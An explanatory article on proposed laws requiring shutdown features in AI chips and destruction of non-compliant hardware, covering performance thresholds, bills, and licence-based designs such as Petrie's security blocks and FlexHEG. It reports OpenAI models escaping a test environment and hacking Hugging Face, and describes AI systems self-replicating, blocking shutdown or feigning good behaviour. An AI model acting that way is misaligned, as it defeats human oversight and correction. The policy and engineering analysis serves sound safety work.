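# Laws requiring a shutdown feature in new computing devices and the destruction of devices without one

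## What such a law would require and why it has been proposed

A law requiring a shutdown feature in computing devices would make manufacturers build certain new machines so that they can be stopped from computing. A device could stop when it receives a command, or when its permission to run expires without being renewed. The press calls this feature a "kill switch". Some people who fear that humans could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want such a law for the chips on which AI runs, and some of them also want chips without the feature to be destroyed. As of December 2026, no enacted law appears to require the feature in AI chips, but there are engineering designs, bills in the US Congress and draft treaties. Older laws have required safety features in other products or ordered the destruction of unlawful ones.

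The proposal contains two rules, and a legislature could adopt either without the other. The feature rule bans making, importing or selling a covered device (one of the kinds the law lists) without a working shutdown feature. The destruction rule lets the state seize and destroy non-compliant hardware, meaning covered devices that lack the feature or whose owners have disabled it. The destruction rule is awkward to apply to existing stock, meaning devices made or sold before the requirement takes effect, because their owners broke no law when they bought them.

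### The chips, and why they are easier to control than software

The devices concerned are mainly accelerators, chips built for AI that carry out thousands of multiplications and additions at once, where an ordinary processor does a handful. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers developed for drawing images and AI researchers adopted around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The GPUs in AI data centres now differ from those in gaming computers in having high memory bandwidth and circuitry specialised for AI, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Developers use them first to train a model, which means setting the billions of numbers (the weights) that make it up, and then to run it.

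Each chip also holds firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls its hardware. Firmware runs before any program the user installs, so a check in the firmware can keep the chip from starting. The manufacturer can update firmware after sale, and a skilled owner may be able to change it too. Nobody can change the circuits after the chip leaves the factory, so a shutdown feature built into them is harder to remove but cannot be added to chips already sold. This limits what any law can do about older machines.

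Software is much harder for a regulator to control than hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips and a government may have no way to show its rivals that none remains. A chip can be in only one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing hardware a good point of control. Large installations are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips, unlike files, can be physically withheld from users. Computing power can be measured, and a few companies dominate several key stages of manufacture.

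### The case for a switch in the chip

Members of Congress took up the idea of shutdown switches for AI after an incident in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) had cited a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half favoured a pause in development. The poll is evidence of fear and political demand, but not of how likely the danger is.

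Island Problem's *Centralized Off-Switch*, an essay on a website about AI risk, gives the simplest version of the argument for putting the switch in the chip. It predicts that AI systems will become better than humans at hacking. Such a system could keep finding new software flaws and use them to copy itself onto perhaps millions of machines, and switching off the hardware where it started would leave the copies running. Shutting down all AI hardware would give people a chance to remove the copies while there were still few enough to manage. The essay treats requiring the switch as realistic because essentially two companies, TSMC and Samsung, make the chips that AI runs on, and TSMC makes the vast majority.

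The same essay advocates the switch but lists many drawbacks. The switch would concentrate control over the world's computing and would need unprecedented coordination among governments. Companies or countries might break into the mechanism to turn off a competitor's data centres. An AI system might block the switch, or behave well until it no longer mattered. A massive number of GPUs already in use lack the switch. The essay still supports it on the grounds that a flawed last resort is better than none.

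Two of the essay's premises need qualifying. Its count of two manufacturers omits China's SMIC, which lags behind TSMC but operates under Chinese law. Its scenario of millions of infected devices is also beyond present technology, because a terabyte of weights is far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Today a large model copying itself would have to find servers with accelerators. The threat is therefore smaller than the essay suggests, but the remedy looks better, because a law requiring a shutdown feature would cover those servers. This may change as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and he thinks control through hardware would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

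### From the feature rule to the destruction rule

A rule requiring a shutdown feature would, on its own, cover only machines made after it takes effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips already in data centres will stay in operation for a substantial transition period, during which a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity would remain outside any control built into hardware. The delay would begin even earlier, because new accelerators take years to design and longer to displace old ones, as Petrie concedes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), his design for a chip with a built-in switch. The rule would never cover chips made under a government that has no such law. The destruction rule is meant to remove all these machines because a dangerous system could run on them.

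The case for destroying old devices depends on what the shutdown switch is for. If the aim is to keep anyone from training a dangerous model, a scattering of old chips would matter little unless someone could link them together, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, on Barnett's figures. Once a dangerous model exists, however, it can run on a single cluster of only a few GPUs, so nearly every old accelerator could be used to run it. Barnett thinks that containing such a model might be prohibitively difficult, which is why he wants governments to act before anyone trains one.

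He does not ask for destruction, either. Under his plan, governments would gather existing chips into monitored data centres, where today's models would keep running. As a last resort, states would power down their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm this. Draft treaties address the same problem of hardware in other countries. Destruction has an advantage over monitoring because destroyed chips need no inspection. But it also ends any useful work the chips were doing, and a government that changes its mind cannot get them back.

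In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger made a more radical proposal, which was to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them rather than require a shutdown feature. He calls this systematically dismantling the compute (computing power) supply chain. Like the off-switch essay, his proposal relies on the concentration of the industry. TSMC leads the world in making the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them. Krueger also argues that data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above their value.

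Krueger's main reason is political. He thinks governments that wait will end up choosing between mass surveillance and letting anyone build dangerous AI, or will bomb data centres in a panic. Removing the hardware, he argues, avoids all of these outcomes. He also thinks this remedy will become less effective as chip-making knowledge spreads and more chips go into circulation. He expects consumers to lose little except AI, but this is hard to accept as it stands, because TSMC also makes processors for phones and laptops and he does not say which production lines would remain.

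### Stopping a model, a data centre or a chip

People use "kill switch" for very different acts. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them by level of intervention, from the physical infrastructure that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical means to carry out a shutdown, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The action can be narrow or broad at every level. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and can block one network address or cut the connections among many.

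The developer is responsible for stopping a model. It does this by refusing new requests and shutting down the copies on its own servers, while unrelated work in the same building carries on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, points out that this fails if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. It can also fail to stop an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. An agent consists of a model and a short program around it, called the harness. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* (2026) that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's.

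Stopping a data centre means cutting its power or its network connection. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that this could be "trivially easy" for one building. Colgan and colleagues are less confident when the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order takes time, and disconnecting the building from the electricity grid may not stop it, because in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A successful cut also stops everything else in the building, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against housing AI chips with important non-AI computing.

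A built-in shutdown feature is useful when a chip's operator refuses to stop it, or when nobody knows who or where the operator is. A willing operator can simply unplug the chip. A feature that waits for a command works only if the command can reach the chip. With a usage licence, which is a signed digital permission to run for a limited time or number of operations, the chip stops when the authoriser, the body that issues the licences, withholds the next one. The authoriser need not know where the chip is, and according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the chip can check its licence without a network connection.

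A chip-level stop halts everything the chip is doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic, since many threats do not require a full halt and other work shares the same system, and proposes hardware that slows AI by degrees. The feature also does not help officials decide when to use it. They would still have to work out where an incident comes from and the least disruptive way to end it, two of the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues want answered before any shutdown order.

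### The case against

Opponents argue that a mandatory shutdown switch would endanger ordinary computing to address an uncertain threat. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chipmaker Nvidia lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, traffic management and self-driving cars as uses of its GPUs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the debate, and a law confined to data-centre accelerators would not affect most of those uses. Sastry and colleagues recommend such a limit, which would exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.

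Limiting the law's scope does less to address the worry about sabotage. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) describes a remote shutdown mechanism as a high-value target for hackers that access controls can only partly protect. The paper discusses AI companies' own systems, but the concern applies even more to chips, because one mechanism could shut down many companies' machines at once.

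The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objects that foreign customers would fear that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. The US Commerce Department has since forced the developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its systems, which set a precedent for models, though not for hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible controls, finds that the main objection to remote disabling is political rather than technical, because many states would not accept such concentrated leverage.

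In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that a government could use such a power fast enough to end an intrusion, and expects companies to do no more than the law requires. The Hugging Face case gives some support to his doubt about speed, since OpenAI took days to publicly connect the break-in with its own systems. The article also reports concern that the proposal was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. That concern was fair in July, but by October Klaassen and Frazier were writing about a series of incidents. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says that AI already runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that officials would have to find all of it. She is right about small models, but the largest ones still need accelerators.

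### What the current bills regulate

Most of the bills before Congress would leave chips unchanged. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. The bill would place duties on large AI developers and their models. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which failed on the Senate floor in September, rests on the same premise, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets out the ban he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent systems.

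Two bills cover hardware. One, which Sanders introduced to halt the building of data centres, would also ban the export of AI chips to countries without comparable protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The other, the Chip Security Act, concerns where exported chips end up. CSIS reads the draft as avoiding any language that suggests a mandatory kill switch, but an opinion piece in CyberScoop claims that the bill mandates one.

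Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry the decision out. A chip law would start from the means, and its drafter has little AI legislation to copy. The decisions come in roughly this order, because the early answers limit the later ones:

1. Which devices the law covers.
2. What the shutdown feature must do, and how hard it must be to remove.
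3. Who may use it, and on what grounds.
4. Which national statute carries the requirement.
5. What happens to existing stock.
6. When the state may seize and destroy non-compliant hardware, and whom it must pay.
7. What other countries have to agree to.
8. How the rules fit with trade law and with other countries' laws.
9. How to detect violations, and what to do about countries that stay outside the agreement.

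## Choosing which devices are covered

A law on shutdown features could cover every device with a processor, every device with a graphics chip or AI unit, data-centre accelerators above a performance threshold, or only groups of chips above a certain total size. A narrower law would burden fewer people but leave out more machines that can run AI.

### Four possible scopes

The broadest law would cover almost all electronics, including the more than one billion phones sold each year and the processors in dishwashers, tractors and cars. It would miss very little, but thousands of companies with no connection to AI would have to redesign their products, most of which could never run a dangerous model.

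Limiting the law to devices with a graphics chip or an AI unit (a part of the processor reserved for AI calculations) would exempt dishwashers and tractors. It would still cover nearly every new phone and laptop, with chips from Apple, Qualcomm, Intel, AMD and others. Most of these devices are weak. *What is TOPS?*, a guide from the retailer Micro Center, gives 40 trillion operations per second as the requirement for the AI unit in an "AI PC". That is about a fiftieth of the speed of Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip usually used as the standard of comparison.

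There are probably at least several million data-centre accelerators in the world. CSIS cites estimates that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022, and an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A law covering only data-centre accelerators would miss gaming cards and powerful laptops. Its cost would fall mainly on cloud and AI companies, though *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that scientists use the same chips for physics and weather simulations.

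A law that covered only clusters, meaning groups of chips that can work together, would affect the fewest owners. But manufacturers would have to build in the shutdown feature without knowing whether a chip will end up in a cluster or alone in a workstation. A threshold for individual chips is therefore a better basis for the manufacturer's duty. A cluster threshold is more useful for duties on owners, such as registering their chips.

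### How to write a performance line

The United States already has a performance line in its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, lists restricted chips under category 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), for which Scher and colleagues give this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

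MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip performs, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Qualcomm (2024) places this step at the core of AI workloads. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Including it stops a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter, less precise numbers.

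An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

The formula excludes "sparse" figures, which assume that software has arranged the model to let the chip skip some of the work. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that some companies publish sparse figures, so a drafter cannot rely on advertised numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first chip rule, in 2022, counted "operations" without defining them, and exporters complained that they could not calculate their chips' scores. The bureau adopted the more precise TPP in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For some exports to China, it now requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample of the chips, and a shutdown law would need a similar check.

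Under the 2023 rule, category 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could reach the same total TPP by buying more small, fast chips. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some chips with lower performance density. The rule exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Both categories were still in use in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulations.

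A general-purpose computer falls under 4A090 even if it contains only one listed chip. When a commenter asked for an exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security refused because exporters could then evade the rule by building chips into larger products. A shutdown law would need the same provision, or importers could bring in unlawful chips inside servers.

### The limit of 16 H100s

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. This limit equals a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,440. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, set a much higher threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud providers had to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000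 H100s, and had links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The low limit is based on how long training would take. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which their draft requires monitoring of a training run, and two years to reach 10^24, the level at which it bans one. The chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would own that many. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but acknowledge that a lower limit is harder to enforce. They think governments could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

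*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, a reply to critics on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It*, defends a limit of eight chips on the grounds that setting the limit too high would lead to everyone's death, while setting it too low would only keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects. This is a good reason for caution for anyone who accepts that premise, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be eight rather than one, which has to be decided on the practical arguments about hobbyists and enforcement.

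### What the limit means in gaming cards

Nvidia advertises the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. This figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity. Halving it removes the effect of sparsity, and multiplying by the bit length of four gives a TPP of 6,704. Reaching 16 H100-equivalents would therefore take 38 of these cards.

The table compares other chips. In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, the developer tzakharko measured the A19 phone chip at about 7.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and estimated 70 trillion for the M5 Max laptop chip. The score for AMD's MI325X, a data-centre accelerator, comes from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

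| Chip | TPP | Approximate number equal to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 (phone) | 120 | 2,112 |
| Apple M5 Max (laptop, estimated) | 1,120 | 226 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,704 | 38 |
| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | 15,840 | 16 |
| AMD MI325X (data centre) | 20,800 | 12 |

Thirty-eight cards in 38 homes are much less useful for training than 38 cards in one rack. Chips that train a model together normally have to combine their results after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, each exchange is about 160 gigabits. That would take almost three minutes over a home connection of one gigabit per second, but about six seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second. Training can take many thousands of steps, so the delay quickly makes it impractical. Methods that exchange results less often would weaken the protection that slow connections provide,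 and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing.

Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. They also count chips that share a location or that their owners have networked to work together. Read literally, the location rule would cover a gaming café with 38 top-end computers, even if nobody there had trained a model. The executive order avoided this problem by requiring both high computing speed and fast links.

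Slow links do less to stop people from running a finished model. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 38 of them hold about 1.2 terabytes, and 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold slightly more. Barnett put the largest open models at around one terabyte. A limit chosen to prevent training would therefore allow unmonitored clusters big enough to run one copy of such a model. If the shutdown feature is meant to stop copies of an escaped model, the law has to cover individual chips well below the cluster limit.

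### What phones and laptops can run

A law that covers only a few kinds of device is enough only if the AI that can run on exempt devices is harmless. In 2026 phones run only small models, which are useful for jobs such as summarising messages or translating. Expensive laptops can run much larger ones. Scher and colleagues counted gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, among the near-frontier models of 2025. Its roughly 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each, so they fit in a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

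A law limited to data-centre accelerators would not cover some laptops able to run a model that was close to the frontier a year earlier. That gap is tolerable as long as dangerous abilities require a model of around a terabyte. If they appeared in a model a sixteenth of that size, lawmakers would have to extend the law to high-end consumer machines or accept that it could not stop every copy.

### How a fixed line ages

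Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year, the low end of Barnett's range. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. After five years it would have to be about 0.07, or roughly one M5 Max laptop. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, by the same estimate. The draft agreement would restrict AI research to slow this trend, but a product law on chips would not restrict research.

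Ordinary hardware is also getting faster, which is a reason to raise the performance threshold for covered devices, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it. In 2006 the US government replaced an older measure of computer performance because it rated machines built from cheap, widely available processors as equal to high-end supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). If algorithms and consumer chips both keep improving, eventually no single threshold will cover dangerous computers without also covering ordinary ones.

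Supporters of a numerical line reply that a regulator can revise it, as has happened with the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its chip categories in 2023, a year after introducing them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the policy on exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

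The 2026 change also added a second measure, memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that more bandwidth allows larger models and more efficient use of the chip. TPP does not measure bandwidth, so Nvidia's H200 has almost exactly the same TPP as the H100 even though its memory is faster.

The power to revise a threshold or limit also needs a procedure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold for AI models but has no formula for making them automatically. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the cluster limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

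Lowering the threshold later is less effective for a built-in feature than for exports. A new export threshold applies to the next shipment, but a shutdown law cannot add circuits to chips already sold. CSIS says that major chip design changes typically take two to three years. If the hardware needed for a given model keeps shrinking threefold each year, it would shrink by a factor of 9 to 27 in that time. A legislature that plans to lower the threshold later should therefore set the first one well below the level that worries it today.

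### Signs of a badly drawn scope

People can soon see from the chips manufacturers sell where a threshold has been set in the wrong place. Nvidia designed its H20 chip specifically for the Chinese market. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the tests in category 3A090.b begins. The bureau had already tightened its rule in 2023 because chips below the 2022 threshold were still useful for training advanced AI.

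A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten predicted that a law on AI chips would start the same cycle. Chipmakers would design a product just below the law's threshold, it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would respond by extending the law to practically every computer. The export controls fit the first part of this prediction better than the last, because the bureau exempted most consumer chips when it widened its categories.

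A score close to the limit does not prove evasion. AMD's MI325X comes within 200 points of the 21,000 limit, but the 2026 rule names the chip as an example of what it allows. The bureau seems to have set the limit so that this chip would be allowed.

Exemptions can weaken a law as much as a badly chosen threshold. Whether a company "marketed" a chip for data centres depends partly on the company's own advertising, which is why the cap of 4,800 matters. The bureau also exempts DNA sequencers and network-security appliances from 4A090, whatever chips they contain. If a shutdown law copied that exemption, buyers could get chips without the feature by buying those devices.

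CSIS reports that the Chip Security Act uses categories 3A090 and 4A090 but excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data where it arises rather than in a data centre. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, above the 4,800 line, so the bill would cover it if consumer hardware were not excluded. A drafter who wants to exempt gamers' cards could limit the exemption to cards below a stated TPP and require manufacturers to report how much computing capacity they sell under it. The regulator would then see from the sales figures if data-centre operators started buying exempt cards by the thousand.

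## Specifying the shutdown feature

Once a law lists the devices it covers, it has to define the shutdown feature precisely enough for a laboratory to tell whether a chip has it. Engineers have proposed four main designs: a remote "off" command, a usage licence that expires, a separate processor that supervises the chip from inside a sealed enclosure, and circuits that slow AI work instead of stopping it. A law can combine these designs, since a command or an expired licence triggers the shutdown, the separate processor can check for either, and slowing is an alternative to a full stop.

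### Why a command is not enough

A remote command is the simplest design and potentially the fastest. The authoriser sends a signed message, and the chip checks the signature and stops. In a data centre with a working network connection, this could take seconds. But the command cannot reach a chip that has no network connection and is shielded from radio signals, and officials cannot deliver it by hand if they do not know where the chip is. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects remote commands for this reason.

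He uses an expiring licence instead. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the pedal in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it. Shielding does not help the owner here, because it also blocks new licences.

Lawful owners can still keep their machines offline. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests they could renew their licences whenever they have a connection, or receive them by physical delivery. At a military or medical data centre that never connects to the internet, a member of staff might bring in a new licence on a storage device every few days.

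*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing system with three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter measures how much it has done, and a "throttling action" slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The meter could count hours, energy, calculations, data moved to and from memory, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. Each licence can carry a serial number and the identity of one chip, so that it works only once and only on that chip.

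Some of this already exists commercially. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of their processors, and Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers that checks the firmware's signature before the machine starts. These products show that a chip can check a digital permission. They are weaker evidence that the check would withstand an owner who has physical possession of the chip and a strong motive to defeat it.

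### Petrie's design, step by step

Petrie's 2025 design builds the licence check into the circuits of the chip. He had earlier proposed a version in firmware, which would be quicker to introduce, but he thinks a sophisticated attacker could concentrate on its few critical points. The newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or sending data in the right direction. Each block also needs its own licence:

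1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the operation it controls does not work.
2. Each block generates a random number 128 binary digits long. The chip sends these numbers to the authoriser, probably through its owner.
3. To approve the request, the authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for each number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the factory builds permanently into the circuit. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the chip contains no secret that would let its owner write licences.
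5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls until a new licence arrives.

Each licence fits only one random number, so an owner cannot reuse an old licence. This protection would fail if a block generated a number that already had a licence, so Petrie estimates how many licences would exist after five years. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years of 365 days, and gets 36 trillion. The correct product is 3.65 trillion. His total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number he uses elsewhere in the paper.

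The mistake does not affect security. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches one that already has a licence is about 1 in 10^25 on his count and 1 in 10^26 on the corrected one. The number of blocks has more effect on the authoriser's workload. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. With 1,000 blocks per chip, it would have to sign a tenth as many.

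The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking the signature, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester doubts the figure of 40,000, because protecting such a small circuit against interference takes extra circuitry. But even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of the chip. The harder problems are probably in engineering and manufacture. Petrie concedes that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout and that faulty blocks could stop lawful use.

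The design uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, some of which use different mathematics, so that one flaw does not unlock the whole chip. His main goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from using more than 10,000 chips without permission. Resisting a national government is a more ambitious goal. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the chip or tested it against physical attack by April 2026.

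The allowance in this design is a number of operations. An allowance meant to last three days at full speed would last six days at half speed, and an idle chip could keep its allowance for much longer. A law that sets a deadline in days therefore needs a meter that also runs down while the chip is idle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the parts that time-dependent controls require. The law should also cap the unused allowance a chip may hold, since each new licence adds to the balance.

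### How long a licence should last

Suppose that each licence lasts three days, that every chip renews its licence on expiry, and that renewal times are spread evenly. If the authoriser stops issuing licences, a third of the chips will stop on each of the next three days, and the average chip will stop after 1.5 days.

An accidental outage has the same effect on lawful users. If licences last three days and the authoriser's servers fail for one day, a third of all chips stop because their licences run out during the outage. In general, an outage of T days stops a share T/L of all chips, where L is the length of the licence in days, until all have stopped at T = L.

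| Licence | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Lawful chips stopped by a one-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | All |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 3 days | 33% |
| 3 days, renewed daily | 2.5 days | 3 days | None |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1% |

The fourth row shows the effect of early renewal. A chip that renews its three-day licence every day always has at least two days left, so a short outage harms nobody. But a deliberate shutdown then takes 2.5 days on average instead of 1.5. No renewal schedule removes this trade-off, because the chip cannot detect whether the authoriser has refused a licence or suffered a server failure.

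O'Gara and colleagues leave open how long each licence should last. That depends on what the shutdown is for. Three days is short compared with a training run that takes months, so a three-day licence would expire soon enough to stop someone from finishing a forbidden model. It is very long if an AI system is already breaking into other computers. Twelve-hour licences would be better in that emergency, but every lawful user would then depend on a service that must never be down for even half a day.

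A law could reduce the conflict by requiring chips to support both a shutdown command and an expiring licence. The command would quickly stop connected chips, and the rest would stop when their licences expired. Licences could then last a week or more without delaying the shutdown of most machines. However, a false command would also take effect quickly, so the law would need stricter rules on who may send commands.

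Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with backup routes such as satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices. The authoriser could also issue shorter licences as a crisis develops. This would help only if the authoriser acted early, because a 30-day licence issued yesterday would still have 29 days to run.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A more elaborate design uses a second processor to control the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor. It can stop the chip from running without a licence and enforce more specific rules, such as a limit on the computation used to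 train a model.

Regulators could change the rules through firmware updates. To make owners install them, the guarantee processor would block the chip if it missed a regular update. Petrie and colleagues give every three months as an example. At that interval, the update requirement would be a very slow shutdown feature, since a chip cut off from updates would run for another 45 days on average. They make the interval adjustable for this reason, and the guarantee processor could enforce a separate, shorter licence. The processor could also check the chip's location. Barnett also suggests requiring new chips to prove where they are to function.

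The enclosure protects both processors. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secret information, including the key it uses to sign reports. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, including a version that would ignite if the device lost power. That version would be hard to reconcile with ordinary product safety, since a battery that died during shipping could destroy the goods.

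Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. A statute should require this separation in any design. Otherwise, someone who gained control of the shutdown system could destroy millions of chips instead of pausing them.

Ansari points out that FlexHEG's single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed security blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. O'Gara and colleagues note that AI accelerators are difficult to seal because they need intensive cooling. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through FlexHEG's guarantee processor.

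The two designs also collect very different amounts of information. A security block only has to count operations, while a guarantee processor has access to all the data going in and out. That access is useful if governments want proof of how a chip was used, for example under a treaty. If lawmakers only need a way to stop the chip, they can avoid the extra privacy risk.

The 2024 memo's goal was to demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari reported that neither FlexHEG nor Petrie's blocks had reached fabrication or physical testing. Petrie and colleagues remain confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and support only simpler rules.

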